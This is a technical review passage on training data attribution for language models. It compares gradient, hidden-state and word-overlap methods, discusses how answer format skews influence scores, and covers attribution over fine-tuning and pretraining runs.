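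Some of the gain may also come from matching answers. Each function has its own answer token, and under log-odds this token was 5 to 11 times as common among a document's ten highest-scoring positions as in the whole document. Without distractors, finding the documents that contain the answer is enough for perfect recall. Distractors contain the answer only once, while the real documents repeat it, so an average over ten tokens could still favor the real documents. The sorting rules share two possible answers, so the answer alone cannot identify the right rule, and recall for these rules was much lower.

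### Answer format

In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked whether gradients reflect what a question is about or how its answer is written. They took questions from five benchmarks, including trivia, school mathematics and predicting the output of code, and converted each benchmark into seven answer formats. Each format asks for a judgment such as true or false, a choice among four labelled options, or a short piece of JSON, a structured text format. The resulting 35 datasets let them vary the task or the format while holding the other fixed.

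For each pair of datasets A and B, they averaged the cosine between the gradients of individual examples. Gradients within a dataset also vary, which pulls this average towards zero, so they divided it by

$$\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}$$

where c_A and c_B are the average cosines between different examples within each dataset. For instance, an average of 0.08 between two datasets whose internal averages are both 0.2 becomes 0.4.

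Across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, datasets with different tasks but the same format class had a corrected cosine similarity of about 0.4, while those with the same task but different format classes had a similarity of about 0.0, no higher than datasets that shared neither task nor format class. This order held from early pretraining checkpoints to the final models.

The method compares the average directions of whole datasets, so it can miss a similarity between two examples that state the same fact. Gradients can carry such specific information, since the dot product succeeded with invented functions once Yu and colleagues had changed the loss. But in an ordinary mixture of fine-tuning data, a shared format can easily outweigh this information.

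Format could also explain an odd result from Li and colleagues, that the gradient methods were almost perfectly accurate on arithmetic. Each type of problem had its own template for the written reasoning, so answers in the same class had the same form. The gradient methods did poorly on emotion, where the answers in every class were single words. For the insider-trading query, whose reply was a numbered plan, DataInf's top-ranked example was a numbered list of ways to recycle paper.

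### Format in data selection

LESS is a gradient method for choosing instruction-tuning data to suit a target task. It adjusts gradients for the Adam optimizer and compares each candidate's gradient with those of a few target examples. It uses cosine similarity so that large gradients don't dominate, and adds up the results over several checkpoints. The top 5% of candidates become the training set. The LESS paper describes the signal as going beyond surface form to the reasoning skills that an example demonstrates.

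Kim and colleagues examined the selections those developers had released, which contained about 13,500 examples for each of three benchmarks, drawn from a pool of 270,000. Multiple-choice answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, as in the pool. Written-out reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the selection for a reasoning benchmark, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for a benchmark with short answers. Multiple-choice answers still made up only about 3% of the MMLU selection, up from 0.9% of the pool. Long answers changed more, falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection.

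Selecting examples that match the target's format can be reasonable. If a model gives the correct letter low probability because it tends to answer multiple-choice questions with a paragraph, training on examples with single-letter answers will lower its loss. Kim and colleagues accept that such data often improves benchmark scores, but object to interpreting the selections as evidence of shared skills. To focus on content, a query could use the difference between the gradients for a right answer and a wrong answer in the same format. The subtraction should cancel much of what the two gradients share, although Kim and colleagues did not test this.

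Jiao and colleagues selected data for three benchmarks, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with LoRA, and found the benefits of LESS hard to detect. RDS+ is a weighted version of RepSim. Compute is measured relative to random selection.

| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three runs | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| RepSim | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6× |
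| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

The three random runs differed by 1.0 to 1.5 points on each benchmark, so most of the differences between methods are too small to interpret. RDS+ beat all three random runs on MMLU and BBH, while LESS never beat all three on any benchmark, even though it uses more compute. RDS+, which scores examples by their hidden states, was therefore the better choice for this job.

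### Can a cheap score stand in for a costly one?

In the tests by Yu and colleagues, scoring 500 documents against 200 queries on one GPU took about 2.9 hours for EK-FAC and two related scores. RepSim took two to three minutes, and BM25 took a few seconds without a GPU. Using a fast score to discard most of the training set and a slow one to rank the rest works only if the fast score keeps the examples that the slow one would rank highly.

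Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, measured how well 12 methods agree. The methods used gradients, the model's hidden states or attention patterns, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. For the comparison, they fine-tuned seven models of up to 8 billion parameters with LoRA on each of five datasets.

For each query, Schoenegger and Roth took 2,000 random pairs of training documents and trained a logistic regression to predict which document one method ranked higher, using only the difference between another method's scores. Accuracy, which would be 0.5 by guessing, was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods used the same source of information. When the sources differed, it exceeded 0.65 only between shared words and text embeddings. Schoenegger and Roth therefore advise filtering with a method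 that takes less compute but uses the same source of information as the more compute-intensive one. For example, a gradient dot product might filter for a Hessian-based score, but RepSim would be a poor choice.

Even within the gradient methods, one result calls for caution. Plain gradient similarity and a Hessian-based score had almost no rank correlation on average, yet each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement on individual comparisons despite disagreement on the full ranking. But a regression with a single score as its input can only keep that score's order or reverse it. Its accuracy for a query is therefore roughly

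$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}$$

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. An accuracy of 0.75 requires a τ of about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is close to zero, the two rankings must have agreed for some queries and been reversed for others. The cheap score would then be a safe filter only after someone had computed the expensive one on enough examples to learn the direction for each query.

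Agreement also doesn't show that either score is right, because this study had no retraining results or known sources to compare them with. A score that takes little compute can still replace a more compute-intensive one from a different family if both do well on the task itself. For example, RepSim could rank training examples differently from LESS and still select equally useful data.

### Why the tests disagree

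Small changes in wording can reverse a test's result. BM25 had nearly perfect recall in Yu and colleagues' tests because the queries and documents shared rare words. In a fact-tracing test, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting documents with related but incorrect ones, such as Google for Microsoft, to break this kind of overlap. The table shows the share of supporting documents among the top 50.

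| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| RepSim | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | – |

The gradient cosine beat BM25 and RepSim on the two smaller models. On the largest model, RepSim tied with the gradient cosine and far outperformed the dot product, although Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods consistently beat BM25 and RepSim here.

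The tests also differ in what makes the right examples hard to find. Li and colleagues kept the number of harmful examples at 20 and made them a smaller share of the data, while Yu and colleagues increased the number of documents but kept each fact's share at 2%. Gradient scores got worse in both cases, but for partly different reasons. When harmful examples are rarer, they are ranked against more unrelated ones, any of which might have a long gradient. When more documents repeat a fact, each has less effect of its own, and the test requires finding all of them.

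The most important difference is whether the right answer comes from a label or from retraining. Yu and colleagues compared the two on 1.56 million training examples annotated with the facts they state. They chose 50 facts that mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, had learned in fine-tuning. They then removed 11,522 examples, as many as were annotated as stating those facts, and fine-tuned again from the pretrained model.

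| Examples removed | Share of the annotated examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (points) | Fall on other facts of the same kind (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| Top-ranked by BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| TRAK, as published | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| Dot product, cross-entropy | 8% | 7 | 3.1 |
| Dot product, log-odds | 17% | 22 | 8.4 |
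| EK-FAC, cross-entropy | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 | 15.3 |

Removing every annotated example did less damage than removing EK-FAC's selection, which contained only about a quarter of them. BM25 is by far the best method in the table when judged by the annotations, but it is worse than all three gradient methods with log-odds when judged by retraining. The gain from log-odds therefore extends beyond retrieval, although keeping only the top ten tokens made little further difference here.

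The last column shows that accuracy also fell on "facts of the same kind", which involve the same relation, such as where a person was born. The removed examples that the gradient methods had found therefore probably included many that taught the model how to answer that kind of question. An annotator looking for the source of one fact would count these examples as errors, even though the model's answer depended on them.

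This experiment did not include RepSim. The closest evidence is RepSim's low score on the one-step tail-patch test in *LoRIF*. A direct test would be to remove RepSim's top-ranked examples from a fine-tuning set, retrain, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of random examples in the same format. If both removals hurt performance equally, RepSim's ranking would mostly reflect format.

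## Attribution to pretraining data

Most of a fine-tuned model's knowledge comes from pretraining, so the source of an answer may not be in the fine-tuning data. Influence scores for pretraining data are much harder to check than those for fine-tuning data, because retraining the model once can take as much compute as the original training. Researchers therefore work with small models, test a short stretch of training, or judge whether the top-ranked passages look relevant.

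### What makes pretraining different

The linear expansion around the starting weights describes some fine-tuning runs fairly well but is of little use for pretraining, because the model starts from random weights, develops nearly all its features during the run, and ends with weights far from their initial values.

Pretraining runs are also far longer. The main model in *MathaMAGICal*, which is tiny by current standards, trained for 91,553 steps, while the GPT-2 fine-tuning runs in earlier sections took between about 48 and 1,750. The error of a first-order prediction tends to grow with the number of training steps that follow an example. The curvature also changes during training, but an influence function uses only the Hessian at the final checkpoint.

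Large pretraining runs also usually stop before convergence, often after one or two passes through the data, so the gradient of the training loss is not zero and an undamped inverse Hessian gives flat directions far too much weight.

Finally, a web corpus repeats most facts many times, which strains the assumption that the effects of single passages add up.

### Exact influence over a full run

*MathaMAGICal*, published in November 2026, tests whether exact influence works under these conditions. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch, half on web text and half on synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic was of four kinds: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, procedures in words, and code. Some training problems required multiplying and then adding, but only the 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying, such as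 taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The main 152M model solved all 200, and models trained without arithmetic solved none.

The researchers used MAGIC to carry the derivative of the test loss back through all 30,518 steps of an 86M run. The vector it carried grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.5%, a number that starts at 1 takes about 17,800 steps to exceed the largest value 32-bit arithmetic can hold. By the end, 44.7% of the 512-token training blocks had infinite or undefined scores, and the largest finite score was 5.5 × 10³⁰.

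Such a score is useless for predicting the effect of removing a block, even if it's the correct derivative. It implies that removing one block would change the loss by about 10³⁰, when random guessing among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8. The linear approximation could hold only for an extremely small change in the block's weight.

Clipping, which limits the length of the vector at each step, made all the scores finite but not accurate. The LDS was 0.22 on one seed and 0.17 on another. Each figure comes from only 12 retrained models, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 12 items has a standard deviation of 0.30. These results are therefore consistent with either chance or a moderate correlation. Clipping also alters the derivative by shrinking the contributions of early steps relative to later ones.

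Raising the smoothing constant under Adam's square root didn't solve the problem, because at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻² the model no longer learned arithmetic.

### Short windows

The scores were far more accurate over short stretches of training. For each stretch, the researchers took a saved checkpoint of the 152M model, trained it for 100 more steps on 25,600 new blocks, and computed attribution scores for only those steps. They then removed a random 1% of the blocks, retrained from the same checkpoint, and repeated this 48 times.

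| Stage of the model at the start | Checkpoint step | Test problems solved | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 1,510 | 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill appearing | 2,114 | 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| Skill forming | 2,718 | 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill present | 4,530 | 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

The lowest figure comes from the window where the skill first appeared. Training may respond less linearly when a model is learning something new, but all four windows branch from one run, so the low figure could be specific to that run.

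The gradient dot product, computed at each window's starting checkpoint, did little better than chance on the same removals. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.10 on four windows of the 86M model, and 0.21 and 0.13 on two windows of the 152M model. Its rankings still looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, so someone who read only the top-ranked blocks would have had no reason to doubt them.

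On the 86M model, the researchers also varied the window length and the batch size. With 512 blocks per step, the LDS was 0.97 to 0.99, but those windows lasted only 25 steps. With 64 blocks per step, it fell to 0.08. The amount of data was fixed, so a smaller batch also meant more steps, and either could have caused the drop. Larger batches did not always raise the LDS. Over 100 steps, it was 0.85 with 128 blocks per step but 0.57 with 256.

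Window length itself seems to affect the LDS. With the batch size held at 256, the LDS was 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. The longer windows must have used more blocks or repeated them more often, which could also have contributed. Overflow can't explain the drop, because a vector that grows by 0.5% per step is only about seven times longer after 400 steps and would overflow only over a much longer window.

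### Single blocks and families of data

Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. The researchers scored the same blocks in four windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or smoothing constant, and the rank correlations between windows ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. The most influential 5% of blocks in each window overlapped with those in the others about as much as expected by chance.

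Patterns across the four families were much more stable. In the first 152M window, worked examples were 2.8 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and 2.6 times as common among the most harmful 5%. For isolated facts, both figures were about 2.1, and for web text both were about 0.2. Similar patterns appeared in other runs and at both model sizes. These patterns show which kinds of data move the test loss most, in either direction, but not whether a family helps on balance.

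The researchers measured this by deleting whole families and training for eight epochs from the checkpoint where the skill first appeared, with three seeds for each deletion.

| Blocks deleted | Test problems solved afterwards (average of 200) |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Procedures in words | 144 |
| Web text | 163 |

The four arithmetic families ranked in the same order as in the window scores, but this is modest evidence because four items have only 24 possible orders. The zero for worked examples is also ambiguous, because they were the only family written in the format of the test. The trained models solved up to 99% of problems in notations they knew and at most 2% of the same problems in plain English, so a model trained without worked examples may have failed because it didn't know the format rather than because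 it couldn't do the arithmetic. A simpler explanation for the gain from deleting web text is that the deletion raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%.

### Why the windows bear on fine-tuning

The windows test short continued training from a checkpoint, which is what fine-tuning is, rather than segments of the original pretraining run. The 152M model was pretrained with batches of 64 and a decaying learning rate, but its windows used batches of 512 and a constant rate. The closest match to fine-tuning comes from two 86M models that trained first on web text or code without arithmetic and then on arithmetic alone. Windows in this second phase had an LDS above 0.99.

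The results from these windows therefore support using exact influence on short fine-tuning runs, but are evidence against using the plain dot product even on those runs. The researchers did not correct the dot product for Adam, and doing so might have improved its results.

It is less clear that the failure at 400 steps applies to fine-tuning. MAGIC predicted removals well for GPT-2 and Gemma-2B over whole fine-tuning runs, so a few hundred steps is not a general limit. The 86M model was still early in training, when its behavior was changing quickly, and a fully pretrained model probably responds more smoothly. Rankings may also be more stable in fine-tuning. In Brazilek and colleagues' experiment on animal-welfare texts, several texts reached the top ten in at least three of five runs.

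The full-run results, by contrast, concern pretraining, so they are no reason to distrust influence scores on a fine-tuning run of a few hundred steps.

### Removing a property from the corpus

Another way to test attribution is to remove all the training data that teaches something and see whether the model still learns it. Sindlinger and colleagues did this in November 2026 with GPT-2-style models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences that lacked a given property. The properties were four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland.

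They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each query, they computed each training sentence's influence on the correct version minus its influence on an incorrect version, then counted how many of the top ten sentences contained the property. They computed the influence scores separately with GradSim (no curvature correction), K-FAC, and TrackStar (described below).

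K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. The best recovery rate was 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", at most 51% for words such as "anymore" that need a negation and for a restriction on word order in questions, and 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". For facts, it was 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

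BM25 found reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on question word order, and did worse on everything else. It scored low on facts partly because the test's correct and incorrect versions differ only in the answer, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other leaves little except a search for the answer word. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences using the correct version alone.

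Retraining confirmed the cause much better for grammar than for facts. On the largest corpus, filtering cut accuracy by 32 points for words that need a negation, but by only 3.7 points for facts. Of 601 facts, the filtered model lost 52, so it must have gained about 30 others. Sindlinger and colleagues explain the gains by competition between answers, since a model that was never trained on text about Warsaw can't wrongly give it as another country's capital. But the two models were also trained on their data in different orders, and with only one seed, so some of the 52 losses may be due to chance, with no particular group of sentences for an attribution method to find.

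### Influential sentences without the property

A top-ranked sentence that lacks the property may still be useful. For facts on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Some of the one-name sentences may have taught the model which answers are common. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to dividing each gradient by its length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. The recovery rate doesn't distinguish the useful sentences from these artefacts.

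Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained 67-million-parameter models on Wikipedia for 40 epochs and used EK-FAC to rank sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical preferences. They set aside every sentence that directly showed the grammatical phenomenon being tested and removed the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained from scratch with the same initial weights and data order.

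Removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. The median difference was about 12 percentage points, with a range of 3 to 44. Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less. The effect was also specific to each phenomenon, since removing the sentences for one lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points. A test that counted these sentences as EK-FAC's errors would have underrated the method.

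This is the best evidence that a score requiring little compute can identify important data over a full training run. It seems to conflict with the failure of exact influence in *MathaMAGICal*, but the two tests measure different things. Dai and colleagues only needed to find a group of 60,000 sentences that mattered more than a random group, while a high LDS requires ranking random subsets correctly. They also averaged the query over hundreds of sentence pairs, which should cancel some query-specific noise. EK-FAC works from a single checkpoint with damping, so its scores can't grow without limit as the run gets longer.

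Their models were also trained on each sentence up to 40 times, which is closer to a long fine-tuning run than to a modern pretraining run with one or two passes over the data.

### Models with billions of parameters

Nobody has repeated such tests at the scale of the best-known pretraining studies. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but checked its accuracy only on small networks and the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC scores matched the PBRF about as well as scores from the much slower LiSSA, and both did better than the gradient dot product. This supports the numerical approximation but, as they acknowledge, doesn't establish how well the scores capture what happens in training.

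Grosse and colleagues based their conclusions about the 52-billion-parameter model on reading passages and on the scores themselves. The top passages became more abstract as models grew, and crowdworkers judged most of them relevant. As a control, the researchers scored six famous quotations, and passages containing the exact words ranked highest each time. This shows that the method detects verbatim matches, which a text search would also find. They also set aside passages whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, but they could not tell whether such passages were errors or real influences. The top passages therefore seem to make sense partly because of this selection.

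The sizes of the scores suggest most outputs depend on many passages. A score of 1 means one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the output by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight plotted queries had a passage above 1. If the sizes are right, removing any single passage and retraining would change very little.

In another experiment, Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and computed the influence of different wordings of it. Influence stayed high as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the rest of the sentence made no difference. These results suggest that a model would learn the fact from sentences that end with the name, but only the name from sentences that begin with it. They did not test this by training a model on the sentences, and they note that real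 training might generalise in ways the formula misses.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, did include an intervention. They pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and searched all 365 million passages with a method called TrackStar. For a text *z*, it computes

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt V}$$

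and the score is the cosine between the vectors of the query and the training passage. Dividing by √V, the optimizer's running estimate of each parameter's gradient size, keeps a few large components from dominating. P is a random projection to 65,536 numbers, and R corrects for curvature after projection. Chang and colleagues estimate R partly from the queries, which reduces the weight of whatever all the queries share. Without this, many top passages merely imitated the template of the questions.

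Retraining was infeasible, so the evaluation used the tail-patch test, which takes one extra training step on each of the top ten passages and measures the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's passages raised that probability more than BM25's did, but BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, as judged by annotations or a separate language model. The gap between finding influential passages and finding passages that state the fact narrowed as models grew and trained on more text.

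The tail-patch test is a very short run of continued training, so it is also relevant to fine-tuning. But it can't show what the model learned when it first saw a passage, perhaps 100,000 steps earlier.

Chang and colleagues also found that a method can succeed on a small set of candidates and fail on a large one. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank for the first sentence that states the fact was 0.401 when each query had 300 distractors and 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. They attribute this mainly to TRAK's choice of loss and its failure to normalise gradients.

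A smaller study, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), casts some doubt on TrackStar. The researchers trained a GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia abstracts, then took one gradient step on the ten passages that each method ranked highest. The probability of a sentence the model had generated changed by 8.9% with TrackStar's passages, 8.8% with random passages and 57% with BM25's, counting changes in either direction. The researchers left out the part of R that comes from the queries, which may have hurt TrackStar.

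They also removed up to 100 top-ranked passages from a small corpus of books and retrained from scratch. Their own method ranks passages by how much the loss on each one changes when the model is nudged towards and away from the query. Removing the passages it ranked highest raised the loss on the query most, and the method had also produced the largest increase in most of the one-step tests on that corpus. The test used only four queries and two million tokens of text, so it gives only slight support for using one extra step in place of retraining.

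### Tracing a fine-tuned model's output to pretraining

Attribution that covers only the fine-tuning data can miss the larger cause of a model's behavior. In *MathaMAGICal*, the 86M model pretrained on code solved 130 test problems after its arithmetic phase, while the one pretrained on web text solved 26. Both models had the same arithmetic phase, so the difference came from pretraining, and scoring the arithmetic blocks could not have revealed it.

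The standard influence function can't measure this effect. If fine-tuning converged to a unique minimum, the starting weights would make no difference, and every pretraining example would have an influence of zero. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, restore the link by assuming that fine-tuning also minimised a penalty of (α/2)‖θ − θ_pt‖², where θ_pt is the vector of pretrained weights. The fine-tuned weights θ_ft then satisfy

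$$\nabla L_{\text{ft}}(\theta_{\text{ft}})+\alpha(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pt}})=0$$

If the pretrained weights move by a small amount δ, the fine-tuned weights have to move by α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹δ to keep this equation true. For a pretraining example *z*, δ is the ordinary influence function's parameter change. Apart from its sign and the constant α, the score is therefore

$$\nabla L(q,\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta_{\text{pt}})$$

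It needs two curvature matrices, one for each stage, and Bao and colleagues approximate both with EK-FAC.

The formula assumes that a share α/(*h* + α) of any change in the pretrained weights survives fine-tuning in a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature *h*. With α = 0.0001, that share is 1% at a curvature of 0.01 and 99% at 0.000001. It is reasonable to assume that fine-tuning overwrites changes in high-curvature directions and preserves them in flat ones. But *T* steps of gradient descent would leave a share of about e^(−η*hT*), which falls much faster as curvature increases. Setting α = 1/(η*T*) makes the two shares agree in flat directions, but at η*hT* = 10 the formula still keeps 9% of the change, while training would keep less than 0.01%.

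Bao and colleagues support the penalty by showing that fine-tuning moved the weights of two models by no more than 8% of their original length. But the linearisation experiments showed that a small change in the weights doesn't guarantee a linear response. The original fine-tuning also had no such penalty, so the penalty's strength is a free choice, which they absorb into the damping.

They tested the scores on BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, by asking it factual questions and searching for sentences that state the answers. With damping of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, the two-stage score found more of these sentences than BM25, RepSim or an influence function computed on the fine-tuned model alone. With damping of 10⁻⁴, both influence functions did about as well as the dot product. All the methods were far from perfect, and they didn't test any of them by retraining.

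A passage's relevance is weak evidence that it influenced a model's answer, as a larger example shows. A fine-tuned model with three billion parameters was asked where fortune cookies originated and answered China. The Wikipedia article with the highest two-stage score says that they are not a Chinese tradition and describes a similar cookie from nineteenth-century Kyoto. Bao and colleagues point to the article's relevance, but they had already narrowed the search to texts similar in meaning to the question, so a relevant result was almost certain. Only training without the article could show whether it made the wrong answer more or less likely.
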